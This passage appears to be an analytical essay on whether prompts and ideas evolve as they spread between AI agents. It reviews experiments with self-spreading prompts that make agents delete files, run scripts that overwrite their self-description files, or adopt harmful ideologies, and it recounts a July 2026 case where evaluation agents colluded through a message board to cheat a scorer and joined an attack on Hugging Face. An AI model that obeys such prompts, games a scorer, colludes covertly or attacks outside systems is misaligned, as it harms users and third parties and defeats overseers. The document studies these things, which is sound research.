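Most of the gap between 55% and 17% arose because agents that had saved the prompt in another file often overlooked or dismissed it in their next session and never mentioned it to the new agent. Without the meetings that failed because of the spreading agent, the success rates are much closer, at 71% and 55%.

The self-description file transmits the prompt better because the software forwards the file, unchanged, into every session. However, the agents chose where to save the prompt, and those that chose another file may have been less convinced by the prompt or saved a weaker version. Moving the same text from one file to the other would give a fairer comparison. In one example, the AI welfare prompt spread just as well through other files.

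*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a related benchmark in which agents took harmful actions in 0–5% of normal tasks but in 40–95% of cases where they inherited a harmful plan as work in progress. The benchmark tested only single handoffs.

### Which models passed the prompts on

The researchers developed the action prompts on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the prompts usually worked on Gemini 3 Flash too. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Haiku. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. Even the first agent, which had the prompt as its self-description, deleted it and warned the agent it met. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, but less so when agents started with an empty self-description.

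Susceptibility didn't consistently rise or fall with the models' capability, and a model that resisted one kind of prompt could pass on another. Haiku spread the prompt that deleted a user's files, but in the chains it never spread any of the harmful ideologies. GPT-5.4 resisted an ideology of AI supremacy in the coding teams but was susceptible to the action prompts.

Some of the differences may arise because the researchers had tuned the prompts to Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash. That doesn't explain Sonnet's immunity, because they also tried to develop prompts against Sonnet and failed, even when the prompts called for harmless actions.

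In a mixed population, immune agents make it harder for prompts to spread among the other agents. If a prompt spreads in half of all meetings with susceptible agents, an infected agent has to meet more than two others for the number of infections to grow, or more than four if half of all agents are immune.

### Who was doing the selecting

Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that evolutionary pressure pushes these prompts to copy themselves exactly, "just as biological viruses or computer worms do". This would be an important result for meme theory if the pressure had come from spreading alone, but it came from a procedure that the researchers had designed, which also rewarded prompts for other things.

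A language model first wrote a small set of prompts. The researchers ran each one for two hops, scored it and kept the best. They then gave the model the best prompts with transcripts of their runs, and asked it to identify the prompts' weaknesses and write improved versions. A search usually took up to 14 rounds.

Under the published scoring rules, an ideological prompt could earn up to six points, two for attempts to pass it on and four for how strongly the two receiving agents expressed the ideology. If its content had faded completely, it could earn at most two points, however well it spread. An action prompt could earn up to nine points, including three for carrying out the action. It also earned more if the new agent saved it in the self-description file rather than elsewhere.

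This is artificial selection, as when breeders select dogs for ear shape. Exact copying preserves content, so the scoring would favour it even if it didn't help prompts spread. It may have helped them little in the ideological chains, since the faded prompts infected new agents just as well.

The case for copying is stronger for the action prompts. If an agent garbles the instruction to pass a prompt on, the chain may end there, so exact copying could help such a prompt under any scoring rule. Repeating the search with points only for spreading would test this directly. If the search still produced prompts with instructions to copy them exactly, the researchers' conclusion would be much stronger.

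The model that wrote the new versions had read the transcripts and was trying to fix what had gone wrong, so its changes were deliberate guided variation rather than random mutation. It may have added requests for exact copying straight away, in which case selection had little to do with them. The researchers checked this possibility for certain recurring themes and found them about as common in prompts that hadn't undergone selection, but they didn't count requests for exact copying.

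Luck also affected the scores. Each test had only three meetings per hop, and the score came from the most successful line. A prompt with a 50% chance of success at each meeting would get through both hops in about 77% of tests, but one with a 20% chance would still get through in about 24%. The researchers therefore retested promising prompts over five hops, usually with 20 meetings at each. Many ideological prompts lost their content in longer chains, which isn't surprising because they had been selected for success over only two hops.

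Copying preserved the prompts' words, but the exact wording also seems to have mattered less than the requests for exact copying suggest. When another model rewrote the four action prompts to keep the instructions but remove the recurring themes, most of the new versions spread about as well as the originals over five hops. One did far worse on Gemini 3 Flash, and another did better on Haiku.

### Optimisers that keep the best version

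Other researchers use similar procedures, called prompt optimisers, to improve prompts for ordinary tasks, such as solving maths problems. This work isn't about how prompts spread, but it shows that improvements can accumulate even when a model rewrites the text at every step.

*Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) is an early example. Its program keeps a population of prompts and repeatedly picks two at random. It scores both on a batch of 100 questions, asks a language model to rewrite the better one, and replaces the worse one with the rewritten version, leaving the better one unchanged. The program also rewrites the instructions that tell the model how to rewrite prompts.

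With Google's PaLM 2-L, the program reached 83.9% on a set of school maths problems, compared with 80.2% for a rival optimiser. The winning prompt was little more than the word "SOLUTION". Few people would have thought of it, and a model asked to paraphrase it might easily have lost whatever made it work.

One of Promptbreeder's nine ways of producing a new prompt ignores the existing prompts and works from the task description, so its retention is zero. If Promptbreeder used only this method, it could still pick the best of many independent attempts, but no attempt would build on another. Fernando and colleagues report that an earlier optimiser stopped improving after about three rounds, which they attribute partly to a loss of diversity.

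*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent optimiser that makes larger and better-informed changes. A model reads a record of what an AI system did with the current prompt, including any error messages, and writes a new prompt meant to avoid the same mistakes. The program tests both prompts on a few tasks. If the new one does better, the program adds it to a pool of saved prompts and records its parent. The program also keeps prompts that do best on particular tasks, and doesn't always continue from the one with the best average, so a useful lesson can survive in a prompt that is mediocre overall.

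In one example, a one-line prompt asking for a search query grew into detailed instructions about what earlier searches tend to miss. Across six tasks, GEPA did 6% better on average than GRPO, a method that retrains the model itself, and needed up to 35 times fewer trial runs.

An invented example shows why it matters to keep only the rewrites that improve a prompt. Suppose each rewrite has a 20% chance of making the prompt one point better and an 80% chance of making it one point worse. If each version replaces the last, 50 rewrites lower the score by 30 points on average. If a program discards every rewrite that doesn't score higher than the prompt it came from, 50 rewrites with the same odds raise the score by 10 points on average.

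A population of agents shares some of GEPA's mechanisms. An agent that sends a garbled version of a prompt may still have the original in its own file, and can send that to another agent. Versions that spread well become common without being scored. But GEPA can return to any prompt in its pool, while agents can return to an old version only if one of them still has it. A chance success also helps a version spread as much as any other success, because nobody retests the version first.

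### Twenty hops without an outside editor

In an appendix, Papadopoulos and colleagues report an experiment that is closer to natural selection. They ran the four action prompts for 20 hops, with 20 meetings at each hop. No outside model wrote new versions, so the text changed only when an agent altered it before saving it. To make the changes easier to trace, they deleted all the agents' files except the self-description file after every hop, so a prompt could survive only there.

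All four prompts were still spreading at the twentieth hop. Altered versions of the code-labelling and file-deletion prompts appeared but soon died out, and most surviving copies were identical to the originals. The installation-script prompt survived mostly in versions that kept only part of the original text. The advertisement prompt split into two groups, one that had completely diverged from the original wording and one that was gradually diverging from it.

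The researchers then tested each surviving version in 50 new meetings. They left out the code-labelling prompt, which had produced only one slightly different version. They report that some altered versions of both the advertisement and the installation script infected more new agents than the originals did.

Agents had softened some of the language and added new sections. Some versions also carried a growing list of the agents that had passed the prompt on. No model could have rebuilt those names from its training, so later agents must have copied them, as with the nickname Quillop. The list shows that additions by several agents can build up in one text.

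This is the most direct evidence so far that prompts can adapt while spreading between agents, but it is weak. With a success rate of about 50%, only around ten agents carry the prompt at each hop. A change that doesn't affect spreading and first appears in one of those ten has a one-in-ten chance of eventually taking over by luck. How common a version has become is therefore a poor measure of its quality, which is why the retest was necessary.

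The retest was small too. When the true rate is about 50%, a result based on 50 meetings can easily be off by 14 percentage points. If ten versions all had that true rate, the best of them would score about 61% on average through luck alone. Testing the apparent winners again would help show whether their scores were luck, and repeating the long runs would show whether similar changes win each time.

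Even if the improvement is real, selection may not have caused it. When an agent softens a demanding sentence to suit itself, the change probably also suits the next agent if both run on the same model. The prompt could therefore improve without competition, as the baboons' patterns did. Chains in which every version gets exactly one successor would again test this, because they rule out selection.

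The judge counted an action prompt as transmitted only if the new agent's files reflected the original message. It might have rejected a version that still spread but had changed beyond recognition, so some artificial selection for content probably remained.

The researchers also did not test whether the improvement was cumulative. They compared the final versions only with the original, so a single lucky change could account for the whole difference. To show accumulation, they would need to test the ancestors of a successful version from, say, the fifth, tenth and fifteenth hops, and find that each did better than the one before.

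Some late versions of the advertisement prompt included permission for readers to change it. The researchers suggest that this may have helped the prompt evolve. It would make new variants more likely, unlike the mutation that froze some of Hintze's populations, but it also allows agents to discard whatever earlier versions had gained.

### A short warning and a crowded network

The researchers stopped the action prompts from spreading by adding one paragraph of advice to the standard self-description file. It warned agents about self-spreading ideas and told them not to comply when someone asks them to do something and pass it on. In many cases, the warned agent also got the infected one to remove the prompt from its file.

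The researchers then repeated their search for effective prompts against Haiku agents that had this warning. After 15 rounds and more than 150 prompts, none had spread beyond one hop. The only prompt they single out spread one hop in about 5% of attempts. They tested this only on Haiku, and they don't rule out that a more sophisticated attack could get past the warning.

Their explanation for the failure was that all the successful prompts they could produce had explicit instructions to pass the text on, which the warning described. This is relevant to the dispute over copying because a prompt that asks for exact copying keeps its content but is easy to recognise. If the prompt instead leaves the wording to the host, it is harder to recognise but likely to drift.

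Agents were also less likely to pass a prompt on when they had work to do, mainly because they focused on their project files and lost track of the prompt. Telling agents that they were talking over a social network made them respond with more suspicion and substantially reduced infection rates.

Spreading prompts through a simulated social network was harder still. The researchers built a private imitation of Moltbook and had six agents fill it with posts. A prompt now had to complete a longer cycle, in which a new agent found it in a post, saved it to its files, lost its context, and then wrote a post that infected the next agent. Long searches with Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash produced posts that infected one agent, but none that infected a second. Even a harmless message about belonging to the network failed to spread.

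The agents' own posts were the main problem. In one example, an agent turned a short welcome message with clear instructions into a long meditation on identity, in the style of the philosophical posts already on the site. It mentioned the instructions only as something to reflect on. This retelling destroyed the message's ability to spread, whereas in the paired meetings an ideology could fade while the spreading continued. One likely difference is that readers of a post have only its text, while an agent in a conversation can answer questions and send the full text on request.

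The newest post in the simulation always contained the prompt, which made it easier for the prompt to spread than on the real site. Other features of the simulation may have made spreading harder. The posts came from a small group with similar interests, and returning agents often recognised the same names, which gave them less reason to repeat an invitation.

The researchers had some success only when they stopped relying on the agent to save the message. They changed the installation script so that running it replaced the agent's self-description file with a prepared text. This combination completed one hop about 60% of the time with Gemini 3 Flash and about 5% of the time with GPT-5.4, and it didn't work with Haiku. They didn't test it over more hops, but each newly infected agent would start with exactly the same text as the first, because the script writes the file.

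## Telling common descent from convergence among AI agents in use

In the simulated social network, the researchers knew which post had infected an agent because they had put it there. On a real network, an observer usually sees only that many agents are writing similar things. Suppose 50 agents post about the hearts of diving whales in the same week. The idea may have spread from one agent to the next through their posts. The agents may all have read the same source, such as a news article or the site's own instructions. Or they may have arrived at the subject separately because their models share an attractor.

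A replicator account requires a chain of copying from one agent to the next. When agents all copy the same article, the copying stops after one step, and a change made by one agent doesn't reach the others. If the agents converged, they didn't take the idea from an earlier post at all.

### What each test can rule out

Shared arbitrary details are evidence against convergence. If 50 agents' posts about a whale all call it Quillop, the agents did not each invent the name. They could still have read it in the same article, so a change that first appears in a later post is better evidence that agents copied from one another. If one agent writes "Quilopp" and ten later posts have the same misspelling, those ten probably descend from that agent's post. Scholars use shared copying errors in the same way to work out which manuscript a medieval scribe copied from.

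Timing can rule out a particular ancestor, since an agent can't have copied a post that didn't exist yet or that it never loaded. But an early post is only weak evidence that later ones were copied from it, because if 50 agents arrive at a subject independently, one of them will still be the first to post about it.

A third test is whether the spread continues after the original posters stop. Suppose a group of automated accounts makes 100 posts a day, and each post by any account prompts an average of 0.2 posts by other agents the next day. Those agents then add 25 posts a day, five of them in response to one another. When the automated accounts stop, the daily total falls from 125 to 25, then five, then one. A quick collapse therefore shows that the spread can't sustain itself, but the content of a few posts may still have been passed on two or three times.

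The remaining test measures a baseline. Researchers have the same models write under similar conditions, without showing them any possible ancestor, and count how often the feature appears anyway.

| Observation | Chain | Common source | Convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts share an arbitrary detail | expected | expected | very unlikely |
| Later posts share one agent's change to it | expected | unlikely | very unlikely |
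| Posts continue after the first posters stop | only if each leads to at least one more | only while agents can still read the source | expected |
| The feature is as common in texts with no ancestor | not expected | not expected | expected |

### Themes that appear without an ancestor

Papadopoulos and colleagues ran a baseline test on their own prompts after noticing that the same themes kept recurring in the successful ones, whatever their message. These themes included resonance and echoes, and consciousness and its persistence. Selection might have favoured them because they help prompts spread. Alternatively, Kimi K2.5, the model that wrote and revised most of the prompts, might have tended to write about them anyway.

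To find out, the researchers had Kimi write ten new prompts for each ideology and action, using the original request but no rounds of selection. They also tried a reworded request that gave the self-description file a neutral name instead of SOUL.md and didn't mention that agents lose their context. Another model then recorded which themes each prompt contained.

| Theme | New prompts, reworded request | New prompts, original request | Prompts that scored well in selection |
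|---|---|---|---|
| Resonance, waves, echoes | 23% | 29% | 22% |
| Consciousness and persistence | 53% | 96% | 99% |
| Protocols | 99% | 85% | 93% |
| Fake technical language | 75% | 36% | 45% |
| Agents as "nodes" to be aligned | 85% | 86% | 79% |
| A coming great unity | 45% | 50% | 14% |

Resonance and consciousness were about as common without selection as with it, so these themes seem to come largely from the model that wrote the prompts. The consciousness and persistence theme fell from 96% to 53% when the researchers reworded the request, so the request was also a common source for much of that theme. The category includes any mention of persistence, an obvious subject for a text that has to survive in files.

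The comparison doesn't rule out an effect of selection. A theme that starts at 96% can hardly become more common, and Kimi could restore a theme whenever it revised a prompt that had lost it. The great unity theme did become much rarer, either because it made prompts less successful or because Kimi tended to drop it when revising.

The researchers then gave the reworded request to five other models. Four of them, from different companies, had much the same habits as Kimi, so a mixture of models on a network doesn't guarantee that agents will differ. The exception, Llama 3.3, used consciousness and persistence in only 1% of its prompts, compared with 27–55% for the others.

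The same theme can therefore be weak evidence of descent in one model and strong evidence in another. Suppose an agent that has inherited a prompt about consciousness mentions the theme 90% of the time. If Kimi mentions it 55% of the time anyway, finding it in a Kimi agent's text multiplies the odds of inheritance by only 1.6. For Llama, the factor is 90. These baselines apply to models that researchers have asked to write self-spreading prompts, so ordinary posts would need their own baseline.

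### Whether the themes help prompts spread

A theme can come from the model and still help a prompt spread. To test this in the coding teams, Papadopoulos and colleagues had a model rewrite each prompt in two ways, once without the themes and once around two of them. The second version was a control, since any rewriting might damage a prompt that had survived many rounds of selection. With agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, both versions usually did worse than the original, but removing the themes did more damage, especially to harmful ideologies.

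The results were similar when agents met in pairs. Over five hops, ideological prompts usually spread less well without the themes, although the American dominance prompt spread better. The researchers also repeated the whole search with the themes forbidden. This seemed to make little difference for whales and AI welfare, but it seemed to produce weaker prompts for the harmful ideologies. The action prompts mostly spread about as well without the themes.

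The researchers suggest that the themes may make a harmful message more acceptable to agents, or may lead an agent to contact others because models associate the themes with spreading. They tested the second idea in two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-32B. They compared the models' internal activity under prompts with and without the themes and found a pattern that distinguished the two. When they strengthened that pattern in an agent that had a harmless passion, such as books, and a tool for messaging other agents, the agent sent messages substantially more often.

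These findings are not conclusive, because the themes are hard to define and the results varied a lot between runs. The prompts with the themes may have asked more forcefully for the message to spread, in which case the internal pattern could reflect the request rather than the themes. Removing talk of persistence may also remove a practical reason for saving the prompt.

If the themes do help somewhat, selection and convergence favour the same features, so we can't tell them apart by how common a theme is. The useful measure is how much more common the theme becomes after selection, and most of these themes showed little or no increase.

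### Attempts to spread on Moltbook

Papadopoulos and colleagues also looked for self-spreading prompts on Moltbook, using a collection of 1.4 million posts up to 18 March 2026. They first removed posts from a spam campaign about a digital token, which halved the collection. They then searched for keywords such as requests to repost, which left about 35,000 candidates, and used a language model to narrow these to about 2,000 posts by roughly 400 accounts. Finally, they looked for related posts in three ways, by shared links and unusual names, by shared ten-word sequences, and by similarity in meaning. All three methods found essentially the same groups.

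In nearly every group, one or a few accounts had written most of the posts. The clearest example was a request to post in a particular section of the site and to attach the same request to every later post. Seven accounts, which posted at the same regular rate and probably had one owner, produced the great majority of these posts. Some other agents complied, but activity in the section died down soon after the seven stopped.

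The researchers conclude that the request spread at most one hop. The collapse shows that the request couldn't sustain its own spread, but as in the example of the automated accounts, they could have missed a few second hops. To rule those out, they would need to know which post each agent had read before writing its own.

The partial exception was Crustafarianism, a mock religion based on crabs and moulting. One account wrote most of the posts, but other accounts contributed more than they did in the other groups, and they continued for a while after the main account slowed down. The religion had a website and was popular with people, so some agents may have posted about it because their owners told them to. Its installation command replaced an agent's self-description and memory files with prepared ones, but accounts other than the main one wrote fewer than ten posts containing the command.

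Crab imagery alone would be poor evidence of descent, because the names Moltbook and OpenClaw already suggest crabs. The religion's name and web address are better evidence, since agents are unlikely to invent them independently. The search started from explicit requests, so it could easily have missed ideas that agents pass on without being asked.

### People behind the posts

A chain of copying that seems to run from agent to agent may also run through their owners. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to measure the owners' influence from the timing of posts. Agents that run on OpenClaw wake on a schedule, normally every four hours or more for Moltbook, so Li took irregular posting as a sign that a person was prompting the agent. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15% posted regularly and 55% irregularly, with the rest in between.

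Li then looked for the earliest post on each of six themes that had attracted attention, including consciousness, Crustafarianism and hostility to humans. Three of the first posters had irregular timing, one was between regular and irregular, and Li could not classify the other two by timing. Li notes that no theme began with a clearly autonomous agent, and concludes that people were behind most of the themes.

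The conclusion may be right, but this evidence for it is weak. Only 15% of the classified accounts posted regularly, so four accounts picked at random would include no regular poster about 52% of the time. Li also had no accounts known to be autonomous or human-controlled to test the method on. The main check used a shutdown of about 44 hours, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. Li reports in one place that human-influenced agents returned first and in another that autonomous agents did.

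Many agents wrote about "my human", a theme with a common source in the instructions that Moltbook gave every agent. The instructions used the same wording and suggested sharing something they had helped their human with. Li found this theme in about 17% of posts before the shutdown. Agents could have adopted the phrase without reading each other's posts.

Convergence is a serious alternative explanation for the posts about consciousness. The theme's share fell from 10.2% to 4.0% after the shutdown, and Li argues that it therefore depended on human effort. But Papadopoulos and colleagues built a private imitation of Moltbook, where agents gravitated towards consciousness, digital souls and continuity without any posts from outside. Pairs of models that talk freely often end up on similar subjects. A person may well have prompted the first post about consciousness on Moltbook, but most of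 the nearly 15,000 later posts and comments may still have arisen independently of it.

Li also found that 91% of the material on the six themes was in new posts rather than replies, and takes this as a sign that people were broadcasting it. But an agent that reads a post can pass the idea on in a new post of its own, which is the route the researchers tested in their imitation of Moltbook. Whether a text is a new post or a reply therefore doesn't show whether it descends from an earlier text.

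Li does report something that looks like attraction. In threads started by human-influenced accounts, the average length fell from 119 words in the first post to 65 in direct replies and 16 in replies to those. In threads started by autonomous accounts, the averages were 67, 68 and 38. Li interprets this as movement towards a common equilibrium that erases human influence. But the averages are almost equal in direct replies and then separate again, with longer replies in the autonomous threads. Length is also a poor measure of whether an idea survived, as are the scores in the rewriting chains.

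Evidence on whether Moltbook's agents influenced one another is mixed. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that the site's overall content soon stabilised, but agents that interacted directly did not become more alike, and no lasting shared references formed. This is roughly what one would expect if the agents' similarities came mostly from their models. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) similarly cites a finding by Feng and colleagues that agents drift from their assigned roles towards behaviour typical of their training data. It also mentions a shift towards the kinds of posts that get upvotes, which would mean that selection played a role. However, *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* found that such feedback did little to change what agents wrote.

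### Personas that people carry between chatbots

People sometimes openly carry texts from one model to another. Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, published on LessWrong in September 2025, is about chatbot personas, often called "spiral" personas, whose texts people carry this way. Papadopoulos and colleagues note that some themes in their own prompts also appear in these personas, and that the models in the persona conversations also discuss persisting and spreading.

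The themes are weak evidence that one persona descends from another, because most models produce them when asked to write self-spreading prompts. The same person may also bring out similar personas in two models by talking to both in the same way, even if no text passes between the models.

If someone pastes a text from one chatbot into another, the text has been forwarded, but it may have little effect on the persona that follows. Changing an invented name in the text, or leaving the text out, would show how much of the persona comes from it. Even if the persona inherits details from the text, people choose which texts to save and share, so any selection may reflect people's preferences more than the models' own tendencies.

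### The message board of July 2026

The best-documented case of agents passing ideas to one another, outside experiments designed to study such spread, began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the case with a researcher from Redwood Research and described it in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

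OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. Each had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a string of data, called a flag, as proof. Some tasks had mistakenly been made impossible. Agents looking for a way to cheat noticed that they shared a software repository with other agents, and began leaving messages in its folder names. Roughly 1,200 agents eventually used the main message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to learn how the automated scorer worked.

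Many of the agents had a reason to cheat regardless of the board, because they ran on similar models and had to satisfy the same scorer on the same kind of impossible task. METR reports that many were already working on the main approaches before one agent began to coordinate them, and that this agent complained of "too many duplicate efforts". The agents had also set up another board about five hours before the main one. If the two founders had no contact, even the idea of a message board arose twice.

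The agents did pass on much of what they knew and did through the board. Within an hour of the board's creation, one agent suggested how to work out the flags without breaking into anything, and another later checked the method against a real flag. Any capable agent might discover a correct method independently, so finding the same one in several agents is weak evidence of common descent when nobody knows who read what. Here, however, the messages show one agent giving the method to others.

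A shared mistake, like the misspelling of Quillop, would normally be stronger evidence of common descent. The agents believed that the scorer would read their records and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way, but METR's understanding is that OpenAI had not built such a check. The agents had drawn this belief from a published paper about the test, which others could read too, so sharing it doesn't show that one agent got it from another. At least one such transfer is recorded, though, from the agent that founded the board to the later coordinator.

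Even a shared name can be ambiguous. The founder called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. The coordinator had the same task and also chose a name beginning with PHASEONE, so it could have taken the word from the task or from the founder. In its recorded reasoning, the coordinator wrote that it wanted a name that would distinguish it from the founder, which suggests the founder was the source. Investigators seldom have this kind of evidence about people, although an agent's written reasoning may not fully explain why it acted.

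Some of the agents' jargon is harder to explain by the task alone. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its flag, and they developed commands such as HOLD and VETO to manage their work. Models might arrive at some of these words independently, but they are unlikely to arrive at the whole set that way.

Assignments provide the clearest chain of descent. The coordinator sent hundreds of them, and agents that accepted one often divided it up and passed parts to others. METR sampled the records of 30 agents and found that nine had received assignments that could be traced back to the coordinator. An assignment can change completely each time it is passed on, as when a manager's plan becomes a list of errands, so it can descend from an earlier assignment without being a copy of it.

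The board's growth doesn't show how contagious its ideas were. OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July, so more of them could find the board, and activity fell when many agents' runs ended on 12 July. Messages also stayed on the board, so a newcomer could read an early one directly instead of receiving it through a chain of retellings.

Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, thinks accounts of the attack fit Dawkins's idea of memes better than a model in which whole agents reproduce. He finds it plausible that replication and selection acted on ideas, as agents with access to the board and visible successes persuaded others to join them. He makes this point in passing to explain the limits of his own model of reproducing agents, and does not test it there.

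The description is reasonable if memetic transmission only means that agents learned ideas from one another and passed them on. The board's jargon and technical findings also fit the stricter sense, in which the receiver takes the relevant information from the source. A claim about selection would also need evidence that competing versions of an idea circulated, and that some left more descendants because of how they differed. Counting messages about an idea can't provide that evidence, because one coordinator can make a plan common by assigning it to hundreds of agents.

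Agents that hadn't used the board would provide a useful baseline here too. METR analysed only agents that had used it, but OpenAI had launched tens of thousands, and some of the others may also have had impossible tasks. If those agents also came to believe that the scorer would read their records, the belief could become common without the board. If they never described themselves as "poisoned", that word probably spread through the board.
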